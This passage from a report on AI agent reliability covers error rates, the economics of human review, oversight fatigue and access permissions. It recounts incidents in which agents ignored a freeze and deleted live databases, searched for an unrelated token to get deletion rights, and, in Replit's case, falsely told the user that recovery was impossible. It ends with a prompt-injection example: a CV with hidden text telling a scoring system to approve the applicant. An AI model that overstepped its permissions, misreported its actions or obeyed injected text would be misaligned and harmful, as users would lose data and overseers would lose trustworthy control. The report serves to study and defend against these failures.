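So Ord's correction tightens the limit for anyone who needs high reliability. The 99% row is the least certain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Most of the row also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people that long are almost equally hard for AI. An agent may therefore do about as well on 20-minute tasks as on 3-minute ones, which neither column accounts for.

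It isn't clear that the risk declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If the risk per minute is constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, agents fail most of the high-risk tasks even at moderate lengths, and their successes on long tasks come mainly from the low-risk ones. The combined curve then flattens as if the risk were falling. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

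### Repaired errors and early mistakes

The pⁿ calculation assumes agents never repair their mistakes, which is too pessimistic. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models as customer support agents at a simulated online shop for computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the brand, found nothing and told the customer the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. In another task, it made up a customer's email address, but found the customer another way when a search for that address failed.

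An agent can complete long runs much more often if it repairs its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps ruin the job, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% without repairs to 90%.

Claude made both repairs after a search failed, but many mistakes produce no such signal. Ritchie and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for something his son had bought without permission, even though he mentioned that the package had arrived. Nothing in the shop's system would have indicated that the list was incomplete.

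In a study by Ritchie and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. The researchers argue that results like this help explain why deployed agents run for so few steps. They tested models from 2025, and today's would probably do better. Their analysis also suggests that a single error rate is too simple a measure, because failures clustered by type. Weaker models tended to misuse tools or plan badly, while the strongest mostly failed when they had to infer something the instructions left out.

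Steps can also become harder when they belong to a longer job. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time, largely because its prompt contained more material. The task was artificial, but the results suggest that a team can't assume an agent's success rate on short jobs will hold on long ones.

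A mistake near the beginning can also make later steps useless. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest mistake that led to each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of these mistakes occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the mistake and its visible result was 67% of the run.

In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. This run is hard to fit into a calculation with a fixed error rate per step, because after the agent made a couple of bad decisions, it didn't matter how well it performed each step of waiting.

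In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some part of the system flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty information or decision. These percentages don't show how often agents recover in general, because Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed. They also used Claude to annotate the runs, and in 37 of the 88 runs with human labels, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the people had.

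Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls could have addressed each mistake. Three would have addressed most of the failures: an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored, a statement of the task's requirements fixed at the start, and a new check of the agents' beliefs against the actual environment. Returning the agents to a saved earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Wang and colleagues judged this from the records and did not rerun the jobs with the controls in place.

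Some failures had nothing to do with the accuracy of individual steps, so a better model wouldn't necessarily prevent them. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, an AI provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Average and consistent success

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictable their errors are. A shop's agent might handle 97% of refunds correctly. If the other 3% are always orders paid partly with a gift card, the shop can send those orders to an employee and leave the rest to the agent. But if each refund independently has a 3% chance of going wrong, the shop can't tell in advance which ones to send to an employee, and the agent has only a 54% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

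Real agents fall in between. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate across such tasks doesn't mean that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of succeeding on each one.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 when an agent must succeed in four separate runs of the same task. It would shrink by a factor of four if the hazard were constant and the runs were independent, so agents are more consistent than Ord's original formula implies. Still, a company that tries an agent only once on each kind of request could easily overestimate how dependable it is.

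### Whether longer horizons will remove the limit

Horizons are growing so fast that the limits calculated above may soon be out of date. The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Forecasters have tended to underestimate this growth. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

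High-reliability horizons seem to grow at a similar rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled about as quickly, every 204 days compared with 207. METR expects the same at higher success rates, though it has not measured them. The growth rate is also more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

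If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in about 16 months, or early 2028, under Ord's original formula. With Hamilton's declining risk, it would take 18 to 30 months. These dates are rough because they combine an extrapolated trend with an untested formula, but they suggest that compounding errors could become a much smaller obstacle within a few years for work that resembles METR's tasks.

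Many jobs don't resemble those tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly automatically scorable. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. Its November update included some tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two strongest available, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

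Time horizons estimated from benchmarks may be much longer than those in actual use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the comparison converts general benchmark scores into time horizons and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but METR and Epoch AI found a difference in the same direction.

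A better model doesn't automatically make an existing agent more reliable. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their prompts, tests and software around the behavior of a particular model. Newer models could break those agents, so the teams kept older models running alongside the newer ones.

Longer horizons also matter less when the jobs are short but numerous. A refund takes about six steps, and an agent might already handle 99.9% of refunds correctly. At a shop that pays 10,000 refunds a month, the agent would still get about ten wrong, and unless the shop knew which ten, it would have to check all 10,000 to find them.

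## What it costs to check an agent's work

To find about ten wrong refunds among 10,000, the shop's employees would have to check all of them. At two minutes each, that takes about 333 hours, or 33 hours per mistake. Most organisations use agents to save time, and every hour of checking reduces that saving. Pan and colleagues surveyed builders of deployed agents and found that 80% wanted to raise productivity and 72% wanted to cut the hours people spend on a task.

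### Fast and delayed feedback

When a coding agent changes a program, the new code can be compiled (translated into a form the machine can run) and tested within minutes. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and often where, before any customer uses the program. The agent can then correct the code and rerun the tests, which takes almost no human time. Pan and colleagues describe this as rare. Most of the agents they studied had no fast, automatic way to tell whether their work was right.

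The insurance agent described earlier helps clinicians get approval for treatment. Its builders learn about errors from their consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Suppose the agent misreads one insurer's rules and leaves out a required document. The request looks complete, so the clinician sends it. The rejection arrives weeks later, and the clinic may take months to notice that this insurer keeps rejecting the same kind of request. Even then the cause isn't obvious, because insurers also reject well-prepared requests.

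The delay lets the agent repeat the same fault many times. If the agent prepares 40 requests a day and the missing document affects 2% of them, it will send 72 faulty requests in 90 working days. The delay also makes the agent harder to improve. A team that rewrites the agent's instructions today may not know until next season whether the change helped, and by then the team may have changed them again.

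### How teams evaluate their agents

Without quick tests, teams mostly rely on people to check an agent's work. Pan and colleagues asked builders of deployed agents how they evaluate them, and 31 answered. Of these, 74% had people judge whether the output was correct, 52% used another AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% used both people and a model. Even in a random sample of this size, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The question also covered testing during development, so the 74% doesn't measure how much finished work people check.

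In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct answers). These teams checked their agents with user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of the agent to different groups of users. Benchmarks take a lot of work to build in regulated fields, where there is little public data and experts may need months to collect and label examples. Some teams also adapt their agent to each client's tools and procedures, so a benchmark made for one client doesn't fit the next. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, four started from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

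All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also kept people involved. The model scores its confidence in each answer and passes the doubtful ones to an expert, who also checks a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes the judge made with high confidence, which the expert would miss by checking only the flagged answers.

### When review pays

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that a piece of work contains an error, L the loss if the error takes effect, c the cost of reviewing the work, and d the share of errors that the reviewer detects. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. With review, the organisation pays c every time and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Review is therefore cheaper when

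c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

pdL > c

The left side is the loss that the reviewer can expect to prevent.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong payment loses the full amount. A clerk who earns 50 dollars an hour spends six minutes reviewing each invoice, which costs 5 dollars, and catches 80% of the errors. Review then saves money only on invoices above 5 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 312.50 dollars. It raises the expected combined cost of errors and review from 2 dollars to 5.40 on a 100-dollar invoice, but lowers it from 20 dollars to 9 on a 1,000-dollar invoice.

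| Situation | Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Cost of review (c) | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 80% | $5 | $312.50 |
| The agent makes a tenth as many errors | 0.2% | 80% | $5 | $3,125 |
| The clerk notices half as many errors | 2% | 40% | $5 | $625 |
| Both of these changes | 0.2% | 40% | $5 | $6,250 |
| Each review takes two hours | 2% | 80% | $100 | $6,250 |

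As p falls, the company can leave more of its invoices unreviewed. With a better agent that has an error rate of 0.2%, an unreviewed 1,000-dollar invoice costs 2 dollars on average, less than the 9 dollars it cost with the weaker agent and a clerk. Review can still be justified for large invoices. On a 50,000-dollar invoice, it cuts the better agent's expected loss from 100 dollars to 25. This is one reason a company might sensibly let an agent handle thousands of small payments alone but still insist on approving the large ones, however good the agent becomes.

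When a mistake would cause almost no loss, even a cheap review is a waste of money. This is true for an agent in a sandbox, where mistakes don't harm live systems.

The formula leaves out some costs. If repairing a detected error costs r, the condition becomes pd(L − r) > c. Review also causes delay and sometimes rejects good work, which makes it less attractive. A company that counts only its own losses will review too little when someone else, such as a patient, bears the harm.

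A bigger difficulty is that many teams don't know p, the error rate. Suppose a company checks 100 invoices carefully and finds two errors. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the threshold for review anywhere from about $90 to $2,600. To narrow the range, the company has to check many more invoices or wait for suppliers to complain. Teams without a benchmark have this problem, and those with delayed feedback may have to wait longest. A team that doesn't know its error rate can reasonably review more than the formula would recommend if it did.

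### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A company can review much less of an agent's work if it can tell which parts are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much review different agents need to reach the same reliability. The researchers, mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and an oversight policy determines which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. The researchers chose the policy that required the least review while meeting a reliability target on one set of cases, then checked it on others.

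Without help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so they look equally good on a ranking by accuracy. But to reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Even at 76%, almost a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, an error rate many hospitals would find too high. The method also assumes how well the human reviewer performs, which the experiments described below suggest is easy to overestimate.

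Automated reviewers lower c, which can make even weak checks worthwhile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a Claude-based reviewer that reads proposed changes to the company's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary ones.

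Suppose an automated review costs 50 cents per invoice and catches a third of the errors. At the original error rate of 2%, it is worth running on invoices above 75 dollars. It also leaves fewer errors for the clerk to find, which raises the threshold for human review from 312.50 to about 469 dollars, assuming the clerk is equally good at finding the errors that remain. That may be optimistic, because the automated reviewer probably catches the obvious mistakes and leaves the harder ones. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same errors the agent missed.

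### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment said at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a customer-facing failure in the previous 12 months.

The 61% figure is the share of organisations with at least one failure, not the share of tested agents that fail. If an organisation releases 50 changes a year and each has a 2% chance of failing after it passes the tests, the chance of at least one failure in the year is 64%. The survey result is therefore possible even if tests work quite well on each release. The respondents had also chosen to take part, and some of the failures involved ordinary AI features with no agent. Still, the answers show that organisations commonly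 find problems after a successful test, and a single failure may be enough for a company to keep a person in the process.

Respondents seem to have drawn that conclusion. Asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring deployed systems, and 21% chose automated evaluation. The difference between human review and monitoring tools was not statistically significant.

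*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers often took passing tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, because test results are much quicker to read than code. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code, but people would have to take full responsibility for the tests and make sure they captured everything the designers wanted. People would then be checking the tests instead of the code, which may be just as much work for a complicated product.

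### How well people find errors

The detection rate d is usually a guess, but an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how low it can be. In the experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent to write code for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect that they missed in the last two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

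Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. With a detection rate of 39%, the clerk's threshold in the invoice example would rise from $312.50 to about $634.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but it was often too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the study, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't understand what the result meant.

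Finding defects took time and skill. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Feedback may help, although practice could explain some of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real,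 a more reliable agent would also make its reviewers less attentive, so d in the formula would fall along with p.

It isn't clear whether people would do better at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that he would check a serious one more carefully. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, while an employee reviewing a good agent's work might find a defect in only one task in a hundred. The tasks were also short, and the success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest, so 39% shouldn't be taken as a general detection rate.

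### Records too long to read

Agents that work longer leave more to check. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass. A person would need roughly two hours to read a text of that length. At the clerk's wage, that would cost 100 dollars, so the review would be worth the money only if more than 6,250 dollars were at stake.

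Better displays help less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

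The researchers then tried different ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong line of a price list.

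For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, which the researchers didn't consider a meaningful difference. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. This may be because the display put a green tick beside each requirement marked as complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain.

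Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. To keep the reading manageable, the developers read an agent's plan, looked at test results and skimmed the changes, but rarely watched it work. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Many also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. This may be another reason for the short runs in the survey by Pan and colleagues. A team may stop an agent after eight steps because that is about as much as somebody can check properly, even if the agent could do many more.

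### Approval fatigue and lost skill

Approving each action as it happens spares the user from reviewing a long record afterward, but it interrupts them repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who see one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval can also require more context than it seems to. To judge whether an agent should delete a folder, the user has to know what is in it, why the agent proposed deleting it and what the agent plans to do next.

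High approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading permission prompts. Claude Code users approved nearly all the prompts they saw, as described earlier, but both careless users and careful users with a reliable agent would do that. Telling the two groups apart would require knowing how many of the harmful requests people rejected.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that oversight erodes the skills of the people who do it. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The argument is plausible for AI agents but still lacks direct evidence. Their position paper draws on other people's research, including work on older kinds of automation, and does not include a study of agent reviewers over several years.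 Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, and one person they interviewed said his coding skills were "getting rusty". If that happens widely, companies will lose some of their ability to check their agents.

Some developers are already reviewing work they couldn't have done themselves. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to him.

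### When approval checks nothing

An agent's real autonomy can be higher than its recorded autonomy. Suppose the company requires a clerk to approve every invoice before the agent pays it. This is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an approver. If the clerk always clicks "approve" without looking, the agent is in practice at level 5, d is zero, and the expected cost is c + pL. The company loses as much to errors as it would if the agent acted alone, and it also pays for the clerk's time.

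Most reviewers will catch some errors and miss others, but the company's records look the same whether a clerk catches one error in ten or nine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes a similar point about takeover buttons, whose presence doesn't prove that anyone has effective control. The step counts from Pan and colleagues also don't show how well anyone checked the work, because the person who intervenes may only type "continue".

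A programmer who has switched off all approval prompts but reads the finished change line by line may catch more errors than one who approves every command, so an approval step is poor evidence of how well someone supervises an agent. A company could get better evidence by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many its reviewers find, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their experiment.

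### From writing to reviewing

Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September the share was over 90% of code contributions, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

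Claude leads a much smaller share of the work than it writes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less reliable than a count of code. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that Claude Code users make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the execution to the agent.

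The amount of code has grown much faster than the time people have to read it. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the securities filing. Lines of code give a fair idea of how much there is to read, although Anthropic warns that they exaggerate productivity. No engineer can read 45 times as much code with the same care. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) had already called review a bottleneck and said that customers were skimming many changes they should have read closely. Anthropic was launching an automated review product at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem.

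Other research suggests that the remaining human work can be tiring. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), an experiment on reading code, found that AI assistance increased people's mental workload regardless of their experience or the length of the code. Participants still had to understand the code, but they also had to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own understanding. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said she had to work harder with AI because she was accountable for the result and went through it line by line. But checking doesn't always take more time than before. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, found that review had become a larger part of their job because they spent less time writing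 code, while the amount of reviewing had not increased.

Programming is also the cheapest work to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. That would mean the error rate in the formula is falling fastest in the work that already costs least to review. A company could soon let an agent handle a large share of its code changes unsupervised, while a hospital would still need an experienced clinician to judge each treatment plan and would have no quick way to find out whether the clinician was right.

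Some of Anthropic's figures are evidence against this. On the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave to Claude, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But most of these tasks involved software that the engineers could run, which makes them easier to check than a treatment plan. Anthropic also had Claude judge the sessions, and counted a session as a success if Claude had clearly completed the task without needing correction. A session could therefore have counted as a success even if the engineer had overlooked a mistake.

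## What can go wrong when an agent has live access

How much a missed mistake costs depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose the shop's agent makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 jobs. If the worst it can do is pay a wrong refund of 50 euros, these mistakes cost at most half a cent per job on average. If a mistake could instead delete the shop's order records, at a loss of 200,000 euros, the average could reach 20 euros per job. The error rate is the same in both cases, but L, the loss in the formula for when review is worth its cost, is 4,000 times as large in the second.

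### How permissions enlarge a mistake

An agent accesses other systems with credentials, such as passwords or tokens (strings of characters that identify a program to a service). A token often allows much more than the job requires. The shop's agent only needs to read orders and make small payments, but the most convenient token may come from an administrator's account, which can also delete the customer list. The agent's action space then includes everything the administrator can do.

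A fast agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone catches it. An employee who misreads the returns policy and handles 20 refunds an hour will have paid ten wrongly by the time a colleague notices half an hour later. An agent that handles 20 a minute would pay 600 wrongly in the same half hour. A cap on refunds per hour would limit the damage, though it wouldn't make the agent more accurate.

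Developers usually test changes on data they can delete and replace without harm. If the test version of a program shares its database with the live version, a routine command to delete test data also deletes customers' records. Backups help only if that command can't delete them too.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He used Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and according to SaaStr he repeated this in eleven all-caps warnings. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway, erasing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

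The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him saying he found that the platform's rollback function worked. The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

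The agent was wrong to ignore the freeze and invent an answer, but it had access to live data because Replit's design used one database for both the version under development and the live app. Lemkin hadn't realised this. With separate databases, the agent could have ignored the freeze and destroyed only test data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. As Fortune (2025) reported, he announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

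Under the current rules in Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read live data through a read-only copy but can't change it directly. It could still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes made to the development database, such as a deleted table, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a hurried user could still approve a deletion. Some older apps may still use one database for both development and live data.

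### Two deletions in 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, lost its database in February 2026 while supervising an agent. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a record of everything it manages, but Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of systems that already existed.

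Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record to his new computer and didn't notice when Claude unpacked it and replaced the current record with it. Claude then proposed having Terraform remove everything in its record, calling this "cleaner and simpler". That record now described the live platform, with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev found the proposal logical and let it run.

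The command also deleted the automatic backups. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Claude made the critical mistake, but it had earlier given Grigorev good advice about access when it suggested keeping his new project separate from the course platform. He combined them anyway to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

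PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in a test environment when a credential failed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, then searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. It took nine seconds to delete the live data and the backups stored in the same volume.

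The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours. A weaker model might have stopped when the credential failed, but this agent found another way in. This suggests that greater ability can let an agent gain access its users didn't mean to allow.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He says that Railway, the company hosting the data, offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but he admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists only work in certain projects or environments. Managing a live service's addresses probably requires access to the live environment, so a narrower token might still have been able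 to delete the data. Limiting which actions the token allowed would have been safer.

Crane wrote his account while he still thought three months of data were gone. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars, and he was helping his clients reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. The agent's command hadn't erased a second set of backups that Railway kept elsewhere.

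### The disputed AWS interruption

AWS suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, and the cause is disputed. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, for *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error instead. The engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but they had not done so.

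In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured the access controls. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters.

Amazon's explanation and the Financial Times's can both be true. The access controls explain why the deletion could take effect, but not why an agent would choose to delete a working environment. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to stress the engineer's part. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some of the employees it interviewed were sceptical of AI tools.

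Employees also told the Financial Times that an earlier outage involved another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that the earlier incident hadn't affected any customer-facing AWS service. It then publicly called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

| Incident | The agent's mistake | The access that made it costly | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
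| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | It ran destructive commands during a freeze | Development and live use shared one database | Replit limited its agent to reading live data |
| AWS, December 2025 | It chose to delete and rebuild a live environment, according to the Financial Times | An engineer had unexpectedly broad permissions, and nobody gave a second approval | Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access |
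| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | It deleted everything on a list without checking what the list contained | The same tool controlled the live database and its backups | Grigorev runs the commands himself and keeps backups that the tool doesn't manage |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | It assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | A token for web addresses could delete live data and backups | Railway made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours |

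Most of these changes restrict access or let someone undo a deletion. This doesn't prove that access was the main cause, because a company can change permissions in a day but can't retrain another company's model. But the changes also protect against mistakes nobody has foreseen.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than limits on access. Eleven warnings didn't stop Lemkin's agent, and safety rules in the project's settings didn't stop Crane's. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but didn't mention databases. A person would probably see that the rule's purpose covered databases too, but a model might not. An access token that doesn't allow deletions protects the database however the model interprets the rule.

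### Prompt injection

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still do harm if an outsider tricks it. In prompt injection, an agent is given an outsider's text as data but follows it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruitment system scores job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the system to approve him. The system may do so.

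Websites have long had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Programmers learned to send commands and data separately, so the database never executes what a visitor types. Language models have no such separation, because they process the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single stream of text and predict what should come next. For this reason, David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

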